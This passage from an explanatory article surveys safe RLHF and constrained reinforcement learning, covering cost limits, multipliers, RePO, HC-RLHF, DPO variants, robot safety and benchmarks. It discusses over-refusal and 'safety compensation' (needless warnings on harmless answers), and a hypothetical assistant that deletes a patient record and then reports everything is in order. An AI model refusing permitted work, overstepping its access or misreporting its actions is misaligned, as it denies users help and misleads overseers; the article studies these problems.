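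A second comparison kept the separate reward and cost models but combined their scores at a fixed weight, R − νC, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. As judged by GPT-4, even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than λ, the multiplier adjusted during training. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier should allow the same result. The difference may come from the way λ changed during training, or the best fixed weight may have fallen between two of those tested. The experiment shows that adjusting a multiplier can avoid a search for the weight, but it doesn't rule out a fixed weight that works as well.

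The evidence on over-refusal is weaker. An assistant could avoid harm by refusing every request, but it is too cautious if it won't explain how to kill a stuck computer process. The rise in helpfulness suggests that Safe RLHF did not simply teach the model to refuse. But Dai and colleagues did not separately count refusals of harmless requests, and average helpfulness scores can rise even if such refusals become more common.

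### Harmless answers that offset a harmful one

The costs in the corridor were never negative, so a trip without a collision couldn't make up for one with a collision. Safe RLHF's cost model gives harmless answers negative costs, which can offset the costs of harmful answers when they are averaged. Suppose a model answers five prompts as follows.

| Answer | Cost | Cost with negative values set to zero |
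|---|---|---|
| Gives a soup recipe | −6 | 0 |
| Corrects a cover letter | −5 | 0 |
| Explains photosynthesis | −4 | 0 |
| Summarises a news story | −3 | 0 |
| Explains how to poison a relative undetected | 12 | 12 |
| **Average** | **−1.2** | **2.4** |

The average is below zero, so the model meets the limit, and the update lowers λ. Training then puts more weight on helpfulness, which may make the advice on poisoning more detailed.

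A stricter limit doesn't necessarily help. The model could reach an average of −3 by no longer giving the harmful answer, but it could also lower the cost of each harmless answer by 2.25, for instance by adding warnings to the soup recipe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, and note that it can make some answers too restrictive while others stay unsafe. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were harmful. Training it with a limit on the average did not improve its safety any further.

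### Counting only the harmful answers

Peng and colleagues' remedy, rectified policy optimization (RePO), sets negative costs to zero before averaging, as in the table's last column. The average can then be zero only if no answer has a positive cost. In each batch, RePO trains on the reward alone for answers that the cost model scores as safe. For the others, it subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and divides the result by 1 + λ.

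λ rises after every batch that contains a harmful answer and never falls. Peng and colleagues therefore describe it as a growing penalty and not a true Lagrange multiplier, and they cap it so that it doesn't get out of hand. Once λ reaches the cap, RePO is training with a fixed penalty on harmful answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty from the start.

The table shows their results for two starting models. The SACPO method trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. Helpfulness is the change in average reward from the starting model.

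| Model and method | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, start | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, start | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
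| SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

With Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B, the average cost was almost 7 below zero, yet nearly a quarter of the answers had a positive cost, which the negative costs of other answers offset. RePO reduced that share to less than a tenth without losing helpfulness. For Alpaca-7B, the two rival models were their developers' published versions, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

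RePO was trained against the same cost model that scored these answers, so GPT-4's ratings are the better test. GPT-4 also ranked RePO first, but rated 28 to 31 per cent of its answers unsafe. GPT-4 rated answers to a different set of prompts, which may explain some of the difference. RePO also relies heavily on the sign of the cost. If the cost model wrongly gives a harmful answer a cost of −1, RePO trains only on that answer's helpfulness, and nothing in its objective discourages the harm.

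### Limits on the tail

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the negative costs but considers their whole distribution. It compares the trained model with the reference, which is the model before reinforcement learning. The aim is for the trained model's worst answer to have a lower cost than the reference's worst, its second worst a lower cost than the reference's second worst, and so on. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance.

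The paper's method, RAD, trains on an approximation. It compares the two models' costs rank by rank and requires the average improvement to reach a set amount, counting ranks where the new model is worse as zero. Suppose the reference's five costs were −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the new model's are −6, −5, −4, −3 and 12, as in the soup and poison example. Four ranks improve by 5 each, so the average improvement is 4, even though the worst cost has risen from 3 to 12. The average cost falls by only 2.2, so in this case the requirement is even easier to meet than a limit on the average.

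RAD's proof of lower risk therefore holds only if no worsened ranks remain, a condition that Chittepu and colleagues say is typically almost met by the end of training. A designer can also give the worst ranks more weight. If only the worst fifth counts, as in a limit on CVaR, the new model in the example shows no improvement and fails.

The experiments fit this reasoning fairly well. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the cost model classified 97 per cent of answers as safe under the CVaR weighting, 92 per cent under equal weights and 93 per cent under Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lighter tail, and the reward model usually scored its answers as less helpful. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's for 29 per cent of prompts and more harmful for 25 per cent, with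 the rest tied. The results varied by several points between training runs, so this advantage is small at best.

### A test before release

A trained model may also miss its limit because training measured the average cost on too few answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by setting aside some prompts for a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains under a limit that includes a safety margin. It then runs the finished model on m of the held-out prompts and releases it only if

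average cost + t · s / √m ≤ d

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the model fails, the program returns "No Solution Found" and the developer decides what to do, such as going back to the original model.

With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, the added term is about 0.2. A model with an average cost of −0.1 in the test would therefore fail a limit of zero, while one with −0.3 would pass. The probability of releasing a model whose true average exceeds the limit is at most 10 per cent. This assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and that users send the same kinds of prompt as in the test, which people trying to get round a model's safeguards have good reason not to do.

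The test does not prevent offsetting, because it still applies to the average. A model that gave the five answers in the table in equal proportions would have an upper bound of about −1.06 and pass easily, even though a fifth of its answers would give advice on poisoning.

HC-RLHF also drops the two label terms from the cost model's loss and trains on rankings alone. Adding the same number to every cost would fit those rankings equally well, so a guarantee that the average cost is below zero doesn't mean what it did in Safe RLHF. This seems to me a more serious gap than the normality assumption, because no amount of test data would reveal it.

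In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, the chance of no failures in 30 trials would be about 4 per cent. In another experiment, with one run per setting, HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the last two. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's as less harmful on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29.

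### Skipping the reward and cost models

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model, which takes a lot of memory and computation, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out. Many of its successors build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement-learning stage.

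Some of these methods keep the limit on harm costs. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a version of DPO that also adjusts a multiplier, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) introduced SACPO, a staged method, and extended the problem to several safety measures, each with its own threshold. A developer could then set separate limits on privacy violations and medical misinformation.

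SafeDPO doesn't need a limit or a multiplier. As *BSO* (2026) describes it, SafeDPO reverses the preference in pairs where people preferred a harmful answer to a safe one. In the serial-killer example, the refusal becomes the preferred answer no matter how good the guide is. This resembles a lexicographic ordering, since no amount of helpfulness can outweigh the harmful label. SafeDPO also adds a safety margin to pairs with one safe and one harmful answer. *BSO* criticises this margin as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective.

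*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that existing DPO methods for safety often lead to shortcuts because they reinforce stock refusals that the model would rarely produce on its own. Its method uses a reward model and a cost model only to select training pairs, and looks for safe answers that the model is also likely to produce. If no answer to a prompt has a negative cost, the method accepts one with a slightly positive cost rather than discard the prompt.

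*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates an answer. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the choice of each word as a step in a CMDP and learns the constraints from data. Safe RLHF is still used as a test problem. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses the Safe RLHF objective and a cost model that Dai's group published.

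### Images and robots

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the scheme to models that accept images as well as text, with the same update for ln λ. The change is bigger for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Their harmful outputs are physical events, and costs add up over many steps, as they did in the corridor.

SafeVLA trains a vision-language-action model as a CMDP with a budget for each safety cost. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), its developers also define the unsafe events and deliberately provoke them so that training includes enough examples. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says the developers reported lower safety costs with no loss of task success, including in some tests on real robots.

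*VLSA* (2025) objects that training leaves safety as a soft goal, with nothing to enforce a boundary once the robot is moving. It proposes adding explicit constraints at that point, without further training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) still addresses safety through training but does not trade it off against reward. It learns a reachability value from camera images, maximises reward where that value indicates safety, and trains for recovery near unsafe states. A second model interprets images and scores the danger using a written rubric, so nobody has to label each step. On five benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports 57 per cent less safety cost than SafeVLA on average and a task success rate 0.13 higher.

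*SafeDojo* (2026) trains inside a learned simulator and keeps the multiplier. It uses a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs several attempts at the same task and rescales their scores relative to the group. Suppose one attempt earns 80 points at a cost of 1 and another earns 60 at no cost. With a fixed penalty of 1, the totals are 79 and 60, which rescale to +1 and −1, the same as if there were no cost. *SafeDojo* rescales reward and cost separately, so the first attempt gets +1 for reward and +1 for cost, and the two cancel when the multiplier is 1. But if every attempt in the group has the same cost, the rescaled costs are all zero, and raising the multiplier has no effect.

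### Software agents and commercial models

An assistant that uses software tools can also cause harm through its actions, even if its final answer is harmless. Suppose the hospital asks an assistant to tidy up its appointment system, and the assistant deletes a patient's record before replying that everything is in order. A cost model that scores only the reply would assign a low cost. The cost would have to cover each action, as it does for a robot, and somebody would have to judge actions whose effects appear much later. Safe RLHF, RePO, HC-RLHF and RAD all score single answers, and Dai and colleagues left even multi-turn conversations to future work.

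It is also unclear from the research literature how far commercial developers use explicit limits. Descriptions of Meta's Llama 2, for example, differ. Dai and colleagues list it among systems whose developers weight the scores by hand. In the HC-RLHF paper, Chittepu and colleagues group it in one passage with methods that combine two reward models heuristically, and in another with methods that use the safety model as a constraint. Llama 2 has separate signals in all three descriptions, but none includes a numerical limit on average harm or a multiplier that enforces one. The experiments with Safe RLHF, RePO, HC-RLHF and RAD used models of at most 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how an explicit limit would work in a much larger commercial model.

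## What the benchmarks show

Researchers who work on language models mostly test their methods on prompts they choose themselves. Researchers who train simulated robots have had shared test suites since 2019, so there is much better evidence about how well their methods stay within a cost limit and how much reward they lose.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI's Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released with their case for constrained reinforcement learning, has three simulated robots. Point turns and drives on a flat surface, Car has two wheels with separate motors, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot can be given the task of reaching a series of goals, pressing the right buttons or pushing a box to a goal. It may have to avoid hazard areas on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Safety Gym has 18 environments with unsafe elements, and the layout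 changes every episode so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

The cost is 1 on any step when the robot has one or more unsafe interactions and 0 otherwise. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues limited the average total cost per episode to 25.

Ray and colleagues recommended measuring the final policy's return, its average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes, a cost rate of 0.025 means an average cost of 25 per training episode. The cost rate includes cost within the limit as well as above it, since equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. They conceded that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can average away high costs early in training.

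The table gives their averages over the 18 environments as percentages of PPO's results. PPO ignored the cost, as did TRPO, the trust-region algorithm that CPO builds on.

| Method | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
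| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |

Ray and colleagues ranked any agent over the cost limit below any agent within it, so the two Lagrangian methods ranked well above CPO. The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of PPO's excess cost but kept only a quarter to a third of its return, while CPO kept most of both. This contradicted what Achiam and colleagues found when they introduced CPO in 2017. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors and inferred that their environments were harder. They had also left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 experiments used to shape the cost, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

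PPO-Lagrangian lost more reward on harder tasks. It kept 35 per cent of PPO's return in environments with few unsafe objects, 13 per cent in those with many, and none with the legged Doggo robot. PPO had learned to run with Doggo, so the difficulty of controlling legs does not by itself explain the failure. The constrained Doggo had a low cost largely because it never learned to move around.

### Successors and near-zero cost

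Ji and colleagues took over the suite and released an extended version, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023. It has more robots and tasks, including running below a speed limit, and comes with SafePO, a library of algorithms. Another suite, GUARD, tests TRPO-based methods with a broad range of robots, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024).

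Tests with a limit of 25 are a poor guide to tasks where a single violation is a disaster. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* therefore compared how well methods learn policies that incur no cost. Its six tasks included balancing a pole without turning it too fast, flying a quadrotor along a circular path, pushing a cube with a robot arm and driving in traffic. The paper explains that a limit close to zero is hard to meet over an episode of thousands of steps, because the robot could break it at any step and the total cost doesn't show which action was to blame.

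It instead limited the predicted future cost in every state to 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the predicted cost exceeds this limit if a violation is certain to happen in less than about 229 steps, which gives most robots plenty of time to brake. But a policy with a one in ten chance of a violation on the next step, and no other danger, still meets the limit.

The paper reports weaknesses in each existing approach. Methods that build the constraint into the training objective rarely reached zero cost, even after training had settled. Safety layers tended to reduce reward, and recovery policies were often too cautious. The paper's own method trains the policy with a fixed penalty on predicted cost above 0.1, then corrects each action in up to 20 small steps. The paper reports that this combination learned cautious policies better than the other methods did.

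### A limit of zero

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) also reject positive limits for catastrophic harm. At each update, their method calculates the largest cost reduction available within the trust region and requires only a fixed share of it, 75 per cent in the main tests. It uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward.

They designed it to fix a weakness of CPO, whose recovery steps ignore the reward. Suppose the delivery robot earns its reward by turning into a side corridor, where it can drive carefully or recklessly. The best policy always turns in and drives carefully. But while the robot still sometimes drives recklessly there, turning in more often raises the cost, so CPO never makes the turn more likely. If the robot starts by turning in on half its trips, it can never earn more than half the best return.

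Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five training runs each and a cost limit of zero for the other methods. They measured the share of episodes without violations and the "safe reward", which is the average return with unsafe episodes counted as zero. The table gives both numbers for four of the tasks. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO, FOCOPS solves nearly the same update problem as CPO with less computation, and PID stands for a PID-controlled multiplier.

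| Method | Car Circle | Car Push | Point Goal | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99%, 7.5 | 71%, 0.38 | 68%, 1.6 | 100%, 860 |
| CPO | 99%, 0.96 | 93%, −1.3 | 86%, −1.3 | 100%, 880 |
| C-TRPO | 97%, 0.54 | 88%, −1.2 | 88%, −2.2 | 100%, 4.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81%, 11 | 89%, −0.19 | 79%, 0.09 | 60%, 72 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86%, 7.5 | 65%, −0.13 | 47%, 1.3 | 58%, 510 |
| PID | 91%, 0.96 | 72%, −0.71 | 81%, −1.8 | 84%, 860 |
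| FOCOPS | 96%, 8.1 | 72%, 0.05 | 34%, 2.2 | 100%, 970 |
| P3O | 94%, 7.1 | 76%, 0.29 | 64%, −0.02 | 98%, 110 |

On the easier tasks, several methods avoided nearly all violations and still earned a good reward. On the four push and goal tasks, no method kept more than 93 per cent of episodes free of violations, and every method that kept more than 80 per cent had a negative safe reward. These tasks mainly reward progress towards a target, so a negative return roughly means that the robot moved away from it. SB-TRPO was unusual in earning a positive reward on all four, but between 21 and 34 per cent of its episodes were unsafe.

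When returns are negative, violations can raise the safe reward, because an unsafe episode counts as zero. On Point Goal, CPO's violations improved its score from −1.5 to −1.3. The measure works well only for robots that make some progress.

Wagner and colleagues ran the competing methods with the SafePO library's default settings. Most work with these methods uses positive limits, so some might do better with settings chosen for a limit of zero. But raising their limit to 15 didn't solve the problem. On the easier tasks they became much less safe with little gain in reward, and on the harder ones they gained a modest amount of reward but became clearly less safe.

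### CRAX

CRAX, the 2026 benchmark from Tomilin and colleagues, runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. It handles 340,000 to a million steps per second, 25 to 180 times the best speed of Safety-Gymnasium on the same machine. The full set of tests took two weeks, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate it would have taken nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

The eight tasks use five types of constraint. A robot may have to avoid hazards, stay below a speed limit, keep its body below a given height, keep certain feet off the ground or remain inside a boundary. Each task has three difficulty levels, which makes 24 settings. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method ten times in each setting for 500 million steps, and counted a method as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. A method wins if it has the highest return among the safe methods.

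| Method | Wins out of 24 | Settings within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring the cost | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PID | 1 | 79% |
| Sauté | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO, which switches between reward and cost steps | 3 | 58% |

The fixed penalty, which had a weight of 1 on every task, kept the cost within the limit on seven of the eight easiest tasks but only two of the eight hardest, as we would expect from Ray and colleagues' argument against fixed penalties.

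PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit most reliably, but its returns were often low. On the hardest version of Point Goal, it had a return of 7.0 at a cost of 18.8, while P3O had a return of 56.0 at a cost of 23.5. PPO-Lagrangian's low return was therefore a failure to learn rather than a result of the limit itself, since P3O's return was eight times as high within the same limit. Plain PPO, which is unconstrained, had a return of only 25.7 at a cost of 192.7, so an unconstrained agent's return is a poor guide to what a safe agent could achieve.

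As with Doggo, some methods met the limit on other tasks but had little or no return. On the hardest version of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to keep four of its feet off the ground, all five methods that met the limit had a return of 0.1 or less.

The cost limit of 25 also affects which algorithm wins in the table. On the easiest version of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest return, 37.2, but its average cost was 25.1. It therefore counted as unsafe, and PPO-Lagrangian won with 34.3. An excess of 0.1 is well within the noise between training runs. In three of the 24 settings, PPO met the limit without using the cost signal, so the limit made no difference. Both of PPO's wins came from these settings.

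### Averages over episodes and training runs

In Wagner and colleagues' test on Car Circle, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 22, below the usual limit of 25. But 86 per cent of its episodes had no cost, so the other 14 per cent must have averaged about 157.

Averages can also hide large differences between training runs. On Hopper Velocity, TRPO-Lagrangian was safe in 60 per cent of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 50 points across the five runs. This spread suggests that about three runs produced a policy that was always safe and two produced one that never was. A hospital that deployed one of these policies could not judge its safety from the average.

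Tomilin and colleagues measured how many runs are needed for a reliable comparison. They trained every method 20 times on the eight easiest settings and calculated the 95 per cent confidence interval for the final scores. With two runs, the interval's half-width was about 90 per cent of the average score. It fell to 40 per cent with three runs and 22 per cent with five, and further runs narrowed it less. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to have similar scores. Safety Gym's original results used three runs, as did Zhang and Guo's tests of their modulated reward, so small differences between methods in that work mean little.

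### Long runs of unsafe steps

Eckel and colleagues object that a total cost doesn't distinguish one long violation from many short ones. In their example, two robots skirt a forbidden area and have similar total costs, but one spends up to eight consecutive steps inside and the other at most three. They think the long stay is more harmful and teaches the robot less about where the boundary lies.

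Their measure, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), starts with each training episode's longest run of unsafe steps, divided by the length of the episode. It takes the largest of these fractions in each batch of episodes and averages over the batches:

EMCC = E[ max over episodes in the batch of (longest unsafe run / episode length) ]

They calculate it separately for each third of training and, in their experiments, average only the worst tenth of the batches.

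In the hardest version of their own test environment, CPO and WCSAC, a method that limits CVaR, both had a cost rate of 0.11. But in the last third of training, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC had 0.50, which means that WCSAC's worst episodes were continuously unsafe for half their length. Yet WCSAC's final policy was safer, with an average cost of 0.01, while CPO's averaged 8.28, above its limit of 5.

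An agent can also get a low EMCC by driving straight through danger. In a slightly easier version, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to cross the forbidden area by the shortest route in every episode, spending 9 of 50 steps inside. Its EMCC was therefore 0.18, the lowest of the five methods, although its cost was nearly twice the limit. For this reason, Eckel and colleagues recommend reading the measure alongside the cost.

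The paper doesn't discuss the effect of batch size on EMCC. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while the other methods collected one, and the largest of 20 values is usually higher than a single value. On a circling task from Safety-Gymnasium, TRPO-Lagrangian had an EMCC of 0.58 at the end of training, compared with 0.21 for SAC-Lagrangian, a multiplier method that learns from stored experience. Some of that gap may come from comparing batches of 20 with batches of one. SAC-Lagrangian also had nearly twice the cost rate, 0.33 against 0.17, so it is hard to call its training safer. The comparison between CPO and WCSAC is more reliable because CPO had the lower EMCC despite its larger batches.

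The number of consecutive steps is a reasonable measure of harm for speeding or entering a forbidden zone, but not for collisions, which can be over in a single step.

### Harm during training

A final policy within its limit may have broken it for most of training. Tomilin and colleagues therefore recorded how far the average cost went over the limit during training:

cumulative violation = average of max(cost per episode − d, 0) / d

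On the task where a humanoid had to keep below a speed limit, all four methods compared met the limit at the end, but three had exceeded it along the way. P3O's average excess was more than 25, which was the limit itself. P3O learned faster than both multiplier methods on five of the eight tasks, but had the highest cumulative violation on seven. The table of final results shows its eight wins but leaves out these violations.

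On every task where either method had violations during training, PID control led to smaller ones than the standard multiplier update. This agrees with Stooke and colleagues' results in Safety Gym, but *Saute RL* reported no significant difference.

Training can involve a lot of harm even when the cumulative violation is zero. Point Goal has episodes of 1,000 steps, so a run of 500 million steps that stays exactly at the limit of 25 per episode has a total cost of 12.5 million. The cumulative violation leaves out this cost, which the cost rate would include. Ray and colleagues noted that a learner that stores no past experience has to keep having accidents to learn about them. Nobody could train a robot this way among patients, so such results apply only to training in a simulator.

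### The number 25

Safety Gym's designers left the cost limit out of the environments because they thought the person responsible for a system should choose it. The limit of 25 from their own experiments became the usual choice, although it has no connection with any acceptable rate of injury.

The same cost limit is stricter in some tasks than in others because episodes and steps differ in length. In CRAX, if each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a limit of 25 allows the robot arm to be unsafe for 12.5 per cent of its 200-step episode, the six-legged robot for 5 per cent of its 500 steps and the box-pushing robot for 1.25 per cent of its 2,000 steps. Twenty-five steps last a fifth of a second for the Point robot and 1.25 seconds for the six-legged robot.

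Results at a limit of 25 can still show whether a method can meet a chosen limit. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35, and it adapted to both. Reward fell much more when the limit was tightened by 10 than it rose when the limit was loosened by 10, which fits Paternain and colleagues' proof that the best return is a concave function of the limit. But a method that can keep its average cost to 25 may not be able to keep it to zero. FOCOPS met the limit in 83 per cent of the settings in CRAX, but with a limit of zero on Point Goal it avoided violations in only 34 per cent of episodes.

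### Costs that a simulator knows exactly

In all these suites, the simulator that moves the robot also calculates the cost, so it never misses a collision. A hospital would depend on bumpers, cameras and staff reports to detect unsafe steps. If they missed one unsafe step in five, a robot with a recorded cost of 25 would have a real cost of about 31.

Most of the simulated robots also perceive their surroundings unusually well. In Safety Gym, the default distance sensor reads the positions of objects directly from the simulator, with separate readings for each kind of object. When Tomilin and colleagues gave their robots small camera images instead, no method, not even PPO without a cost limit, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, every method earned less reward, and the constrained methods had more difficulty meeting the cost limit.

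Results on the same task can differ between simulators. Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with PPO-Lagrangian in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. Both runs ended with a return near 3,000 and a cost of around 25, but the CRAX run took about 1 million steps to get there and the Safety-Gymnasium run about 1.9 million. The differences come from the contact physics and the learning code, and real floors and motors add more.

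### Results that depend on tuning

The ranking of methods by reward depends heavily on settings unrelated to cost. PPO's clipping parameter limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 on Point Push, the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, PID and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, while costs stayed close to 25. FOCOPS had ranked first on that task in the main comparison, with a return of 64.3. Changing the safety settings of these methods changed the return by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

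Cost was much less sensitive to the settings that Tomilin and colleagues tried. PPO-Lagrangian, PID and FOCOPS stayed close to the limit under most of them. Sauté was the exception. With its budget's discount factor at 0.95, it exceeded the limit on three tasks, with costs of 84 to 102. At 0.999 it met the limit on all three, but its return fell below zero on two of them.

The multiplier isn't reliable in every implementation. In Eckel and colleagues' tests, with a cost limit of 25 and three runs of 10 million steps, TRPO-Lagrangian ended at a cost of 75 on the circling task and SAC-Lagrangian at 182. Tomilin and colleagues' version of SAC-Lagrangian met the same limit on all four tasks they tested, after 50 times as much training. CPO's results are also inconsistent. It exceeded a limit of 25 in nearly all of Safety Gym, but when Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero on Point Goal,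 it ended at a cost of 9.3.

Some findings recur across the suites. Training on reward alone nearly always breaks the cost limit, usually by a wide margin. With enough training and suitable settings, constrained methods can keep average cost near a positive limit, but they often do so by learning less of the task than the limit would allow. No method in any of these comparisons combined near-perfect safety with useful work on the harder navigation tasks. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy estimates are partly responsible, since these affect every method. They recommend adding separate safeguards when a trained policy is deployed.
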